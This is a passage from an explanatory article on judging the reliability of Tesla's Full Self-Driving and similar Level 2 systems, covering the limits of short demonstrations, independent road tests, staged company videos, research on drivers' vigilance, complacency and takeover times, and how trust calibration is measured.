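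Some safety researchers also think the RAND calculation uses too little evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, one of them objected that it ignores everything about a car except its accident-free miles. Since developers take precautions that already give people some confidence in a car, he and his colleagues asked how much safe driving adds to that confidence. They still found strong claims hard to prove.

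Suppose you think it equally likely that a car makes one critical error per 1,000 miles or one per million. After a flawless 20-mile ride, your confidence in the lower error rate should rise from 50% to 50.5%. After 1,000 flawless miles it should be about 73%, and after 5,000 about 99%. An engineer who has good reasons to trust the design can start with more confidence, but the 20-mile ride adds the same tiny amount of evidence.

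### Errors that don't arrive evenly

The formula assumes that every mile is equally risky, but on real roads the risk varies with conditions. A car might make one critical error per 10,000 miles in ordinary conditions but one per 11 miles in thick fog. If 1% of its miles are in fog, its overall rate is about one error per 1,000 miles. A demonstration on a clear day would make the car look ten times more reliable than it is, and more driving on clear days would not correct that impression.

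European regulators faced this problem when they assessed FSD. Gulf Times' *Tesla faces EU scepticism over automated-driving technology* describes emails in which a Danish regulator said the cars "did perform very well" in Copenhagen's rush hour, and a Dutch one said the system had handled the Arc de Triomphe in Paris well. Nordic officials asked about moose, and whether Tesla really meant to allow hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. The performance at the Arc de Triomphe is impressive, but it is little evidence of how the system would respond to a moose.

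Testers can learn about rare hazards by staging them. The Chinese publication Dongchedi closed a real highway and put 36 cars with driver-assistance systems through a series of dangerous situations. The cars crashed 216 times, according to ITC.ua, and Tesla's coped best. We can't calculate a crash rate per mile from this test, because nobody knows how often ordinary drivers would meet the same situations. But the crashes show failures that most owners could drive for years without seeing.

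Errors also come in clusters. A car that misjudges one junction may misjudge it every day, and one mistake can lead to another. Suppose the average is still one error per 1,000 miles, but errors arrive in bunches of five, so the bunches are 5,000 miles apart on average. The chance of an error-free 1,000-mile test rises from 37% to 82%. Because clustering makes a clean run more likely at the same average error rate, the run is weaker evidence of reliability. Two owners with the same software can also encounter very different numbers of errors, depending on whether their commutes include a junction the car misjudges.

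Software updates also make reliability harder to judge. Two former Tesla employees told Reuters that each FSD update improved some driving behaviours and worsened others, as Carrier Management reported. Miles driven on the old version are good evidence about the new one only if the relevant behaviour hasn't changed, which is hard to know with a single end-to-end network. If an owner drives 900 miles a month and receives a new version every month, a clean record with any one version can at best rule out a rate above one critical error per 300 miles.

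### What outside testers found

AMCI, a commercial vehicle-testing firm, published the most useful count in September 2024. *Tesla FSD Works Well Most of the Time* (Teague) reports that the firm's drivers took a 2024 Model 3 Performance over 1,000 miles of city streets, interstates, mountain roads and rural two-lane roads. They had to intervene more than 75 times, or about once every 13 miles, Futurism reported. FSD's infractions included running a red light. AMCI said that FSD might handle the same stretch of road or junction many times and then inexplicably fail there. FSD did well in most situations, but the firm's verdict was harsh, as quoted in the headline of Dnistran (2024), *Tesla Full Self-Driving 'Occasionally Dangerously Inept' In 1,000-Mile Independent Test*.

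Seventy-five interventions are enough for a fair estimate. If they were independent, the true rate on those roads, with those drivers, was probably between one per 11 miles and one per 17. Although a 1,000-mile test is too short to prove that a car is reliable, it can easily show that one needs frequent intervention. Under the formula, a car that needs an intervention every 13 miles still has about a 21% chance of completing a 20-mile demonstration without one, so roughly one passenger in five could finish the ride believing the car needed no help.

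AMCI repeated the exercise in 2026, before version 15, and covered more than 1,000 miles in fair weather. AMCI (2026) reported that the system had "dramatically improved", with strong lane positioning and vehicle control, though it still had glitches. AMCI complained mainly about route planning and navigation errors, which it called unacceptable for a robotaxi. But the announcement does not include the number of errors or interventions, so readers cannot calculate how large the improvement was.

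The closest available figure comes from a remark by Guy Mangiamele, AMCI's testing director. "Maybe it will take 500 miles or 1,000 miles," he said, but at some point the system will get something wrong. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* took the quotation from a September 2026 New York Times report. Taken literally, his remark implies that the car goes roughly 40 to 75 times as far between errors as the 2024 car went between interventions, though he was speaking loosely and an error isn't the same as an intervention. At one error per 500 to 1,000 miles, between 96% and 98% of 20-mile demonstrations would be flawless.

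In October 2026 ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, reported on about two hours of driving in and around Copenhagen. *Vertrauensfrage 🚗 Tesla FSD meistert viel* (Schock, 2026), an article written with AI tools, lists four errors. The car chose a wrong lane, took the wrong motorway entrance, crossed a solid line while correcting itself and used a bus lane illegally. Xataka's *Expertos en seguridad coinciden*, which quotes the club at length in Spanish, adds that the car went through a red light and would have failed a driving test three times. The two articles disagree about the red light, the worst error, so the count is either four or five. Neither gives the distance driven, so readers can't calculate an error rate per mile.

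Most of the errors ADAC recorded were not critical, since taking the wrong motorway entrance causes a delay but seldom a crash. The car then crossed a solid line while trying to recover from that mistake. The club was impressed by how the car handled a narrow country road, tight alleys and a two-lane roundabout, and surprised that it failed at easier tasks. A car that chooses the right lane on a roundabout may still drive down a bus lane. People tend to assume that a driver who can do something difficult can also do something easy, which is reasonable for humans because they learn the easy parts first.

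Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, chose its test sites with particular rules in mind. It drove about 400 km over three days in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). Tesla's FSD sped on 16 of 29 road segments with a 30 km/h limit and averaged 44 km/h in these zones, HK01's *特斯拉FSD歐洲路試大翻車？* (2026) reported. It also sped in five of 12 residential zones where children may play across the whole street. On one drive, it tried four times to overtake the same cyclist on a type of street where Belgian law forbids this, and the driver aborted all four attempts, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*.

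The group has a cause to promote, and it looked for problems where cyclists and children are most exposed. But it also said the car was cautious and courteous around pedestrians. Its results show that a short test can establish a common fault, because a car that speeds on about half of the segments will do so within an hour. The four attempts involving one cyclist reflect a single mistake about the law, so counting them as four independent errors would exaggerate how much the test found.

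### How companies prepare demonstrations

A company can choose the route, rehearse it and publish its best attempt, whereas an independent tester has to report whatever happens. A car that needs an intervention every 13 miles on average will usually fail to complete a 20-mile route by itself, but a crew that films ten attempts has a 91% chance of getting at least one clean drive.

Tesla's best-known demonstration is a video from October 2016, which opens with a statement that the person in the driver's seat is there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, who directed Tesla's Autopilot software, testified about the video in 2022 in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. He said that the car had followed a route mapped in advance, that drivers had taken over during practice runs, and that a test car had hit a fence in Tesla's car park while trying to park itself. He also said the team wanted to show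 what it could build rather than what customers could use in 2016. The video showed a real drive, but viewers couldn't know how many attempts had gone badly or how little the result applied to other roads.

Tesla also prepared extensively before presenting the Cybercab, a two-door robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, in October 2024. At the event, about 20 prototypes carried guests around the Warner Bros. studio lot near Los Angeles. Two former labelers told Reuters that staff had tested the cars there every night from 6 p.m. until dawn for weeks beforehand and recorded the route. Labelers then spent hundreds of hours labeling kerbs and road markings in the video so that nothing embarrassing would happen.

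Former Tesla employees told Reuters that staff spent months filming traffic lights, signs and other features inside a limited zone before the Austin robotaxi service opened in June 2025. Elon Musk had told investors in January 2025 that the system did not need "high-precision maps of a locality". One former employee said the team had trained a car for a restricted area and that "you can't get creative outside of that". Tesla did not respond to Reuters' questions.

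Mapping a route in advance is legitimate. Waymo maps each city before it opens there, and a passenger in a mapped zone may well be safer for it. But a good ride in Austin is evidence of how the car drives on that city's prepared streets, and an owner in Ohio whose streets nobody has filmed can learn very little from it.

Tesla's European demonstrations looked more like ordinary driving. In Germany, the company offered the public rides in real traffic from its stores, with Tesla staff behind the wheel (electrive, *Tesla brings Full Self-Driving to Europe*, 2025). More than 17,000 people in ten countries took such a ride before the system went on sale, according to Nordisk Bil. If each ride covered ten miles and the car made one critical error per 1,000 miles, only about 170 passengers would have seen one.

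A drive can look flawless simply because the people watching don't know the local rules. In June 2026 Tesla celebrated its approval in Denmark with a video of a car driving itself through central Copenhagen. Watson's *Tesla wollte autonomen Fahrassistenten feiern* reports that the newspaper Politiken checked the video against Danish traffic law and found the car driving in a bus lane and on a cycle path, turning right where a sign forbade it, ignoring a no-entry sign and entering a street closed to cars. Presumably nobody at Tesla noticed the violations before posting the video.

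*Musk-bommert i København* (Fruergaard, 2026) reports that Torben Lund Kusk of FDM, a Danish motoring organisation, asked what would happen if somebody suddenly stepped into the road, given that the car could miss a stationary sign. His worry is understandable, but reading signs and avoiding people are different skills, and the Belgian testers found the car much better with pedestrians than with speed limits. The video is strong evidence that FSD had not mastered Copenhagen's signs, but only weak evidence about the rest of its driving.

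### What miles between interventions can measure

Developers often summarise a test as the distance driven divided by the number of interventions. This figure includes the drives that went badly, and it works best for comparing two versions of the same software on the same routes, in similar weather, with trained drivers who follow the same rules about when to take over. Estimating the intervention rate to within 20% takes about 96 interventions by Kalra and Paddock's formula, so a better car needs a longer test. A car that needs an intervention every 13 miles would have to drive about 1,250 miles, while one that needs an intervention every 1,000 miles would have to drive about 96,000.

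The mix of roads can change the intervention rate even if the software stays the same. Suppose a car needs one intervention per 1,000 miles on motorways and one per 50 miles in cities. A driver who splits the miles evenly will average 95 miles between interventions, and one who spends 90% of them on motorways will average 345. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard of safety data for European regulators, separates crash rates by type of road. It acknowledges that the fleet-wide studies don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or how complicated the situation was. An intervention rate for the whole fleet would need adjusting for the same factors.

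The count also includes interventions that had nothing to do with a critical error. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers can filter out some of these by analysing each incident afterwards to judge what the car would have done without the intervention. Outsiders can rarely repeat that analysis because it requires the recordings and a model of how other road users would have reacted.

Errors that nobody corrects are harder to identify afterwards. In the Copenhagen video, the car broke several traffic laws, and the person at the wheel didn't stop it, despite having a duty to do so. Those violations would not appear in a log of interventions, so the drive would look perfect. The same applies to speeding, which many drivers wouldn't bother to correct.

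In November 2025 Tesla cited more than a million kilometres of internal testing in 17 European countries as proof of the system's ability, but ArenaEV noted that Tesla gave no data on how often a human had to take over. On its own, that number would have shown little about reliability, since it depends on the drivers as well as the car. If drivers catch 90 of every 100 critical errors one year and 45 the next, interventions for critical errors fall by half. The software then looks twice as good, although the only change is that the drivers have become less attentive.

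## Why is it hard to supervise a system that is nearly always right?

Drivers tend to check a car less as it makes fewer errors. Psychologists understood why this is a problem long before cars could steer themselves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge looked at industrial plants, where engineers automated what they could and left operators with the rest, mostly watching for faults and dealing with situations too difficult for the machine. Bainbridge noted that engineers often install an automatic system because it does a job better than a person, then ask the person to check that it is working properly.

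*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) describes three mistakes people make with automation. *Misuse* means relying on it too much. *Disuse* means neglecting automation that would help, often after too many false alarms. *Abuse* means automating a task without considering the effect on the person left in charge, a mistake made by designers and managers. A driver who reads email while a Level 2 car steers is misusing it, but the car's designers share the blame if it requires a kind of attention that few people can keep up.

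Supervision can fail in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, making drivers keep their eyes on the road doesn't guarantee that they will brake.

### Attention fades during a drive

The motoring journalist Jason Torchinsky, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Intercept Obtains Surveillance Footage of Tesla Crash on Bay Bridge*, traces research on this problem to N. H. Mackworth in 1948. Mackworth's volunteers watched a pointer tick around a plain dial for up to two hours and had to respond whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

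A driver has more to look at than Mackworth's observers did, but the event to watch for is much rarer. Mackworth's pointer made a double jump every few minutes, while a car that averages 30 mph and makes one critical error per 1,000 miles will make about one every 33 hours of driving.

Drivers can lose attention without choosing to. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* explains that people's minds tend to wander during monotonous driving, and supervising automation is often monotonous. A driver whose mind is wandering may still be looking straight ahead with both hands on the wheel.

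### Complacency builds over weeks

A rest can restore attention, but complacency lasts longer because people learn it from experience. Each time they check the system and find nothing wrong, the next check seems less worthwhile.

*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) studied people who had never used advanced driver assistance. They took a driving test on two stretches of motorway, commuted in a Level 2 car for six to eight weeks, and then repeated the test. In the first test, they paid more attention to the road with the automation on than when driving manually. In the second, their attention under automation had dropped significantly on the easier stretch, but recordings of their brain activity showed no such drop.

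On their commutes, the drivers used the automation more than 70% of the time. The car gave them more warnings as they gained experience, which Strayer and colleagues took as a sign that they were monitoring it in a more relaxed way. The drivers also did more unrelated tasks as the weeks passed. But this increase did not differ between manual and automated driving, so the automation may not have caused it. The drivers may have got used to the cameras recording them.

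Krikorian cites an IIHS study that suggests a stronger effect. In that study, drivers were more than six times as likely to look at their phones after a month with adaptive cruise control.

Complacency also affects people whose whole job is to watch. When Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, the safety driver had been watching television on her phone, according to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*. The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the driver looked up and took the wheel with less than a second left. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed her inattention in its 2019 report. It also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its safety drivers and for doing too little to prevent complacency.

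The driver of a Tesla Model X died in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 when the car steered out of its lane and into a concrete barrier. Autopilot had been on continuously for almost 19 minutes, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, which EEJournal quotes. The car had alerted him three times to put his hands on the wheel, but not in the last 15 minutes before the crash. It detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds. The NTSB's final report in 2020 concluded that he had probably been playing a game on his phone and had relied too much on Autopilot. After 15 minutes without an alert, he would have had little reason to look up.

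The most extreme lapse in supervision is falling asleep. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

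### Drivers can see a hazard and still not brake

People who drive manually have to keep track of where other road users are, what they are doing and what they will probably do next, because they need this information to steer and brake. Psychologists call this knowledge *situation awareness*. A driver supervising automation can let it lapse for minutes without consequence, then have to rebuild it in a moment when the automation fails.

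Looking at a hazard may not be enough to avoid it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. After 30 minutes of driving with highly reliable but imperfect automation, a vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to avoid. Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibilities. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

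Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers saw the object but didn't understand that they needed to act. A manual driver knows that the car won't brake by itself, but a supervisor has to judge whether it is about to, and has good reason to wait if it has braked correctly for half an hour. At 60 mph, the car travels 54 metres during a two-second wait.

The 28% comes from one staged surprise on a test track, where people may feel safer because they assume that the organisers won't let them come to harm. It is therefore not an estimate of how often drivers miss errors on public roads. But the experiment does show that drivers can have their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel and still not be ready to intervene. Victor and colleagues wanted designers either to build automation that doesn't need the driver or to make the driver's role unmistakable.

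### What "five to eight seconds" measured

Krikorian writes that drivers need five to eight seconds to re-engage mentally when an automated system gives back control. The figure appears to come from a 2015 Stanford University experiment, which the design consultancy Experientia reported in a blog post titled *taking back control of an autonomous car takes five to eight seconds*.

The experiment put 27 people in a driving simulator. After ten minutes of automated driving, a voice announced that the automation was off, and the driver immediately had control of a car travelling at 45 mph. Depending on their group, drivers had two, five or eight seconds before they reached a bend where construction work closed a lane. Of the nine drivers who had two seconds, one drove off the road, one went into the oncoming lane, and one hit an excavator. All the drivers who had five or eight seconds got through.

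The researchers chose to give drivers five or eight seconds of warning, and did not measure how long drivers took to re-engage. They did not test three or four seconds, so the experiment can't show that drivers need five, or that five is enough for nearly everyone. If 28% of all drivers would fail with five seconds' warning, a group of nine would have about a 5% chance of getting through without a failure. The participants also had no other task and most watched the road, so someone looking at a phone might need longer.

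Other studies produced different figures. A University of Leeds team concluded that drivers need at least six seconds, along with some cues from the car, to take control in time to avoid an accident (Insurance Journal, 2016). Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers in a simulator took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take control, according to *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017). These drivers faced no emergency, so the slowest may have had no reason to hurry. In emergency braking, drivers of automated cars take five times as long to respond as people driving manually (University of Southampton, 2017).

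A driver's takeover time varies with the circumstances. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies and found that drivers took over faster on average when the situation was more urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when the alert used sound or vibration. They were slower if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) notes that, in this research, drivers who have more time also tend to take longer but perform better. A short takeover time can therefore mean that the driver was alert, or that they had to rush.

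An average also hides the drivers most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that individual drivers could be much slower than the mean, and that the meta-analysis measured how soon drivers took over, not how well. In a simulator experiment with 32 drivers, *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* recorded steering reactions of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds when a Level 2 system reached its limit in a bend. Although these reactions were quick, even with the extra time drivers needed to move their hands to the wheel, every driver ended up in the oncoming lane.

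Most takeover research gives drivers some signal that control is passing to them, but a Level 2 car may fail without giving one. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes a car that hit an engineering vehicle at a construction site on an urban expressway in December 2022, on a clear night with good street lighting. The car braked and steered only as it approached the site, and it gave the driver no warning before the collision. In a failure like this, drivers first have to realise that something is wrong, and a study that times them from an alarm does not measure how long that takes.

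### Not knowing whether the system is on

*Mode confusion* means being wrong about which parts of the driving the car is doing. In some cars, turning the wheel cancels the automated steering but leaves cruise control running. The car keeps holding its speed, so the driver may think it is still steering. Super Cruise's green light bar is one attempt to make it obvious whether the car is steering.

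Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, may have made this mistake. On 14 July 2026, his Tesla Model S drifted into oncoming traffic in Palo Alto and collided with a Mercedes. He said he took his eyes off the road "for two seconds" to look for his phone, which had slipped between the seats, according to CBS News' *49ers' Kyle Shanahan takes blame for crash*. Police confirmed his account. He broke several bones and had a concussion, and the other driver had minor injuries.

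Shanahan later said he had been using Autopilot, which he had used in some form for nine years. According to CBS Sports' *49ers' Kyle Shanahan says his car was on autopilot*, he didn't know whether it had malfunctioned or he had accidentally switched it off while reaching for the phone. Some later accounts went further, with Vanguardia's *A medida que las computadoras toman el control de los autos* reporting that the system was apparently off and Carscoops that he had wrongly assumed it was on. Unless the car's data settle the question, the crash is only a possible case of mode confusion.

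Kyle Shanahan's accident is better evidence of complacency. According to Carscoops, he said he had "zero worries" when using Autopilot at 20 mph. At that speed a car covers about 18 metres in two seconds, far enough to reach the oncoming lane if nobody is steering. But NBC Sports' *Kyle Shanahan says his Tesla was on autopilot before accident* (2026) reported that he also thought everyone had done something similar to a degree. People do drop phones and look down in ordinary cars, so we can't know whether he would have reached for the phone without Autopilot.

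Drivers who know that the system is on may still find it hard to tell how much control they have. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people overtook traffic in a virtual-reality simulator. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcycle without warning, as if it had failed to detect it. With one design, the driver and the automation could turn the wheel at the same time. With the other, the driver took full control by applying enough force to the wheel, and the automation gradually resumed steering once that force had stayed low for more than a second.

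The participants felt less in control when the car resisted their steering or its actions seemed to conflict with what they wanted. George and colleagues treat these results as preliminary because the participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from a university community. Participants also knew they might have to prevent a collision, so the experiment is better evidence of how it feels to correct a car than of whether drivers notice a rare error.

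### Drivers get out of practice

Bainbridge expected operators to lose skills they seldom used, and then need them when the automation failed. Such failures often happen in unusual conditions, when even a practised operator would find the work hard.

Drivers can be less coordinated as soon as they take over. People who steer manually look where they want the car to go and turn the wheel to match. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that automated steering breaks this connection between eyes and hands. In an earlier experiment it describes, drivers whose cars steered themselves looked farther ahead but drove less steadily after taking over to avoid an obstacle.

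It is harder to establish whether ordinary drivers lose skill over years of Level 2 use. Strayer's drivers had the car for only two months. Someone who uses automation on motorways may still get plenty of practice in town, but a system like FSD can do most of the town driving too.

Tesla has compared Autopilot to the systems pilots use in clear conditions. In Scientific American, the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner objected that an airliner cruises about eight miles up, where the pilot usually has several minutes, a checklist and a crew to help if something goes wrong. Pilots may get as bored as drivers do, but they have more time to recover.

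### When a better system causes more crashes

If drivers prevent a crash whenever they catch a critical error, a supervised car's crash rate is the number of critical errors per mile multiplied by the share that drivers miss.

Suppose System A makes one critical error per 100 miles and its driver misses 1 in 1,000 of them, so the car crashes once every 100,000 miles. System B makes one critical error per 1,000 miles, but its driver has relaxed and misses 1 in 50, so the car crashes once every 50,000 miles. System B therefore crashes twice as often, even though it makes a tenth as many errors.

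| System (invented figures) | Miles per critical error | Errors the driver misses | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| B | 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 50,000 |
| C | 10,000 | 1 in 5 | 50,000 |
| D | 1,000,000 | All of them | 1,000,000 |

Better software lowers the crash rate if errors fall by a larger factor than the driver's miss rate rises. Between A and B, errors fall by a factor of 10 while the miss rate rises by a factor of 20. If B's driver missed 1 error in 100, the two systems would crash equally often, and if the driver missed fewer, B would be safer.

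Drivers can't miss more than 100% of the software's errors, so software that keeps improving must eventually become safer than System A even if nobody watches the road. System D is the safest car in the table, even though its driver adds practically no protection. Ann Carlson, a former federal road-safety regulator, allows for this. She told Vanguardia that the technology becomes more dangerous in some ways as it improves, unless it is good enough not to cause problems, and that it isn't that good yet.

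The table's miss rates increase steeply because I chose them to show that the reversal is possible. Real drivers may relax less than this.

The share of errors that drivers miss can also rise when drivers stay just as attentive. Suppose a car makes 100 critical errors. Ninety are slow drifts, which drivers always catch, and 10 are sudden swerves, of which they miss half, causing five crashes. An update that fixes all the drifts cuts errors by 90%, but the five crashes still happen, and the share of errors missed rises from 5% to 50%.

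Crashing less than an earlier version is also a low standard. By RAND's figures, American drivers had one reported crash per 530,000 miles. A system with B's error rate would match that rate only if its driver missed no more than 1 in 530 errors. If drivers missed 28%, as they did in the test-track surprise, the software would have to go almost 150,000 miles between critical errors to match it. Nobody outside the manufacturers has reliable figures for both the error rate and the share of errors drivers miss in any car now on sale, so outsiders can't place those cars in the table.

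### Drivers who catch the errors

Many drivers do supervise well. In the test-track experiments, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the obstacle, even though it appeared after half an hour of nearly perfect automated driving. Strayer and colleagues found that people tended to stay engaged while using Level 2 automation and used it less when driving became more demanding. If drivers switch the system off before the difficult parts of a trip, it has fewer chances to make the errors they would struggle to catch.

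Some drivers take over before an error has any effect. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* draws on interviews with users of FSD Beta, an early release of Tesla's software. One driver was waiting to turn right while a woman stood at a crosswalk. "My car's gonna try to hit her, I know," the driver recalled thinking, and when the light changed, the car turned towards her. Another turned the system on near a railway crossing, saw the train shown on screen as a line of lorries, and braked when the car began to accelerate towards it.

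These drivers had learned where the software was weak and were ready for it. Their success is good evidence that people can supervise at least some automation. But FSD Beta gave its users frequent practice at correcting it, much as System A would, and newer software gives them less. One driver in the interviews noticed an object in the road only because their fiancé pointed it out.

A supervised system can also help someone who would drive badly without it. Carscoops mentions Carolyn McBride, a 72-year-old Model Y owner who has trouble seeing at night and says her Tesla kept her from hitting a pedestrian. The car may well make her safer on nights when she would have driven anyway. But it may also encourage her to drive on nights when she would have stayed at home, and she would struggle to notice a pedestrian the car missed.

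Some researchers would rather have the computer supervise the human. De Winter and colleagues, who think people are probably inadequate supervisors of today's driving automation, tested this arrangement in a simulator study with 91 participants. The person drives, and the computer takes control only when an eye tracker indicates that the person is distracted. A computer doesn't get bored while it waits, but the person has to do the tedious driving that many people buy Level 2 systems to avoid.

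## How is drivers' trust measured, and what brings it into line with what the system can do?

Researchers want *trust calibration*, a match between a person's trust and the system's actual reliability, rather than as much trust as possible. Drivers who trust a car too much (*overtrust*) stop watching it, and those who trust it too little (*undertrust*) switch it off and lose any help it could have given.

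Walker, Forster and colleagues argue in *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) that overtrust is the more serious risk at lower levels of automation, where the driver has to catch the errors. At Levels 4 and 5, the main risk is that people will avoid a system that works.

### What well-matched trust looks like

Most of this research builds on a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See. They defined trust as a person's attitude that a machine or another person will help them achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. They also distinguished three aspects of how well trust fits a system's capability. *Calibration* is the overall match between trust and capability. *Resolution* is how much a person's trust changes when the capability changes. *Specificity* is how narrowly the trust applies, either to one function of the car or to one moment.

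Suppose a car makes one critical error per 10,000 miles on dry motorways but one per 100 miles on city streets at night. A driver who trusts it moderately everywhere may be about right on average, but her trust has poor resolution, so she watches too closely on the motorway and not closely enough in town. Another driver trusts the car to keep its distance but not to read traffic lights, so his trust has functional specificity. If his trust also falls when low sun shines into the cameras and recovers when the sun has gone, it has temporal specificity. These qualities help a supervising driver decide when to concentrate hardest, which matters because nobody can concentrate fully for a whole trip.

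Lee and See also distinguish trust from reliance. A driver who trusts the system completely may still switch it off because she enjoys driving.

In 2015 Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir divided trust by where it comes from. *Dispositional trust* is a person's general tendency to trust automation. *Situational trust* depends on circumstances such as the weather, the traffic and how confident the driver feels. *Learned trust* comes from the person's knowledge and experience of the system, and some of it forms before the first drive, through advertisements and friends. An owner may trust FSD after a year of good drives (learned trust) and still not trust it at a flooded junction (situational trust). Walker and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse learned and situational trust.

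### How researchers measure trust

The simplest way to measure drivers' trust is to ask them about it. In the questionnaire that Jian and colleagues published in 2000, people rate 12 statements, some about trust and some about distrust. Moritz Körber's later questionnaire has separate scales for the system's reliability, how well the person understands it and what they think of its developers' intentions, among other things. Both measure overall trust, but they are too long to fill in at every junction.

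The Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving is shorter, with six items that people answer straight after an event. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) lists them. People rate whether they trusted the automation in that situation, whether they would have done better themselves, whether the car performed well enough for them to do something else, how risky the situation was, whether the car made an unsafe judgement and whether it reacted appropriately. Some experimenters ask just one question aloud while the person drives, but Walker and colleagues advise against single questions unless there is no alternative.

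Researchers can also watch what drivers do, though each kind of behaviour has causes other than trust.

| Measure | What researchers record | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire after the drive | Trust in the system overall | Memories fade, and one score hides differences between situations |
| Short scale or single question | Trust at one moment | The question may remind people to watch the car |
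| Gaze | How much the driver looks at the road | The driver's mind may be elsewhere |
| Hand position | How ready the hands are to steer | People may be following instructions or getting comfortable |
| Takeovers | How often the driver takes control | Some drivers are bored or enjoy driving |
| Use | How much of the trip the system is on | People use systems they don't fully trust |

None of these methods measures calibration by itself, because researchers also need to know how reliable the system is. They can set the failure rate in a simulator, but usually can't determine it on public roads. Road studies can therefore show that owners trust their cars, but not whether that trust is justified.

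### When answers and behaviour disagree

*Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (2025) compared Levels 2 and 3 in a simulator with 25 drivers. The car behaved identically for everyone. The experimenters told one group to keep their hands on the wheel, a foot over the brake and their attention on the road, as in a Level 2 car. They told the other group that the simulation would handle everything but that they had to be ready to take over, as in a Level 3 car. Everyone then went through eight near misses. The researchers scored hand position from 1 (both hands off the wheel and at rest) to 5 (at least one hand at the top of the wheel).

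The Level 2 group averaged 3.60 and the Level 3 group 2.45, which the paper interprets as lower trust in the Level 2 group. Scores on two trust questionnaires, including the one by Jian and colleagues, did not differ significantly between the groups. The paper concludes that drivers' behaviour may show something about their trust that questionnaires miss.

A simpler explanation is that the Level 2 drivers held the wheel because the experimenters had told them to. In that case the hand scores reflect obedience, and the groups may have trusted the car about equally, as the questionnaires indicated. The individual results don't support hand position as a measure of trust either. Only one correlation between hand position and the questionnaires was significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one expected, with Level 3 drivers who reported less distrust holding the wheel higher. With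 so few drivers and so many correlations, this could be chance.

Ayoub and colleagues also studied Level 3 automation, and found a mismatch between people's trust ratings and their decisions about taking over. They showed 42 university students 30 short videos per session of an automated car in difficult situations. In the first ten, the car either always coped, to create overtrust, or always failed, to create undertrust. In the next 20, it failed one, four or six times, depending on the session. The students' ratings on the situational scale quickly adjusted to how often the car was failing, whichever videos they had seen first. But when a video paused and they were asked whether they wanted to take over, their choices still depended on the first ten videos. Students who had first seen the car succeed were more likely to agree with what it did.

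People may therefore change their stated opinion of a car faster than their habits. If the same is true on the road, an owner could sincerely say that the latest update has made her wary, yet keep using the car as before. However, the students were answering questions about videos, so the "behaviour" in this study was what they said they would do.

Drivers' answers about trust can also agree with their behaviour. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had 40 people drive a simulated Level 3 car on a motorway, with videos to watch on a tablet. In one drive the weather was sunny and the car was highly reliable. In another it rained heavily, the car sometimes drifted slightly towards the lane marking, and the participants believed that part of their pay depended on how well they drove.

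| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Average number of takeovers | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Share of time looking at the videos | 42% | 27% |

These participants trusted the car less when conditions got worse, and they acted accordingly. The low-risk drive always came first, so practice could have affected the results, but Ebinger and colleagues point out that practice usually increases trust. Looking at a video 42% of the time would be dangerous in a Level 2 car, but it isn't misuse in this experiment because a Level 3 driver is allowed to look away.

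Ebinger and colleagues cite three other driving studies in which trust was correlated with how closely people monitored the car, and two in which it wasn't. A trust score is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether drivers are watching the road, and researchers who want to know that should measure where drivers look.

### What Level 2 owners say

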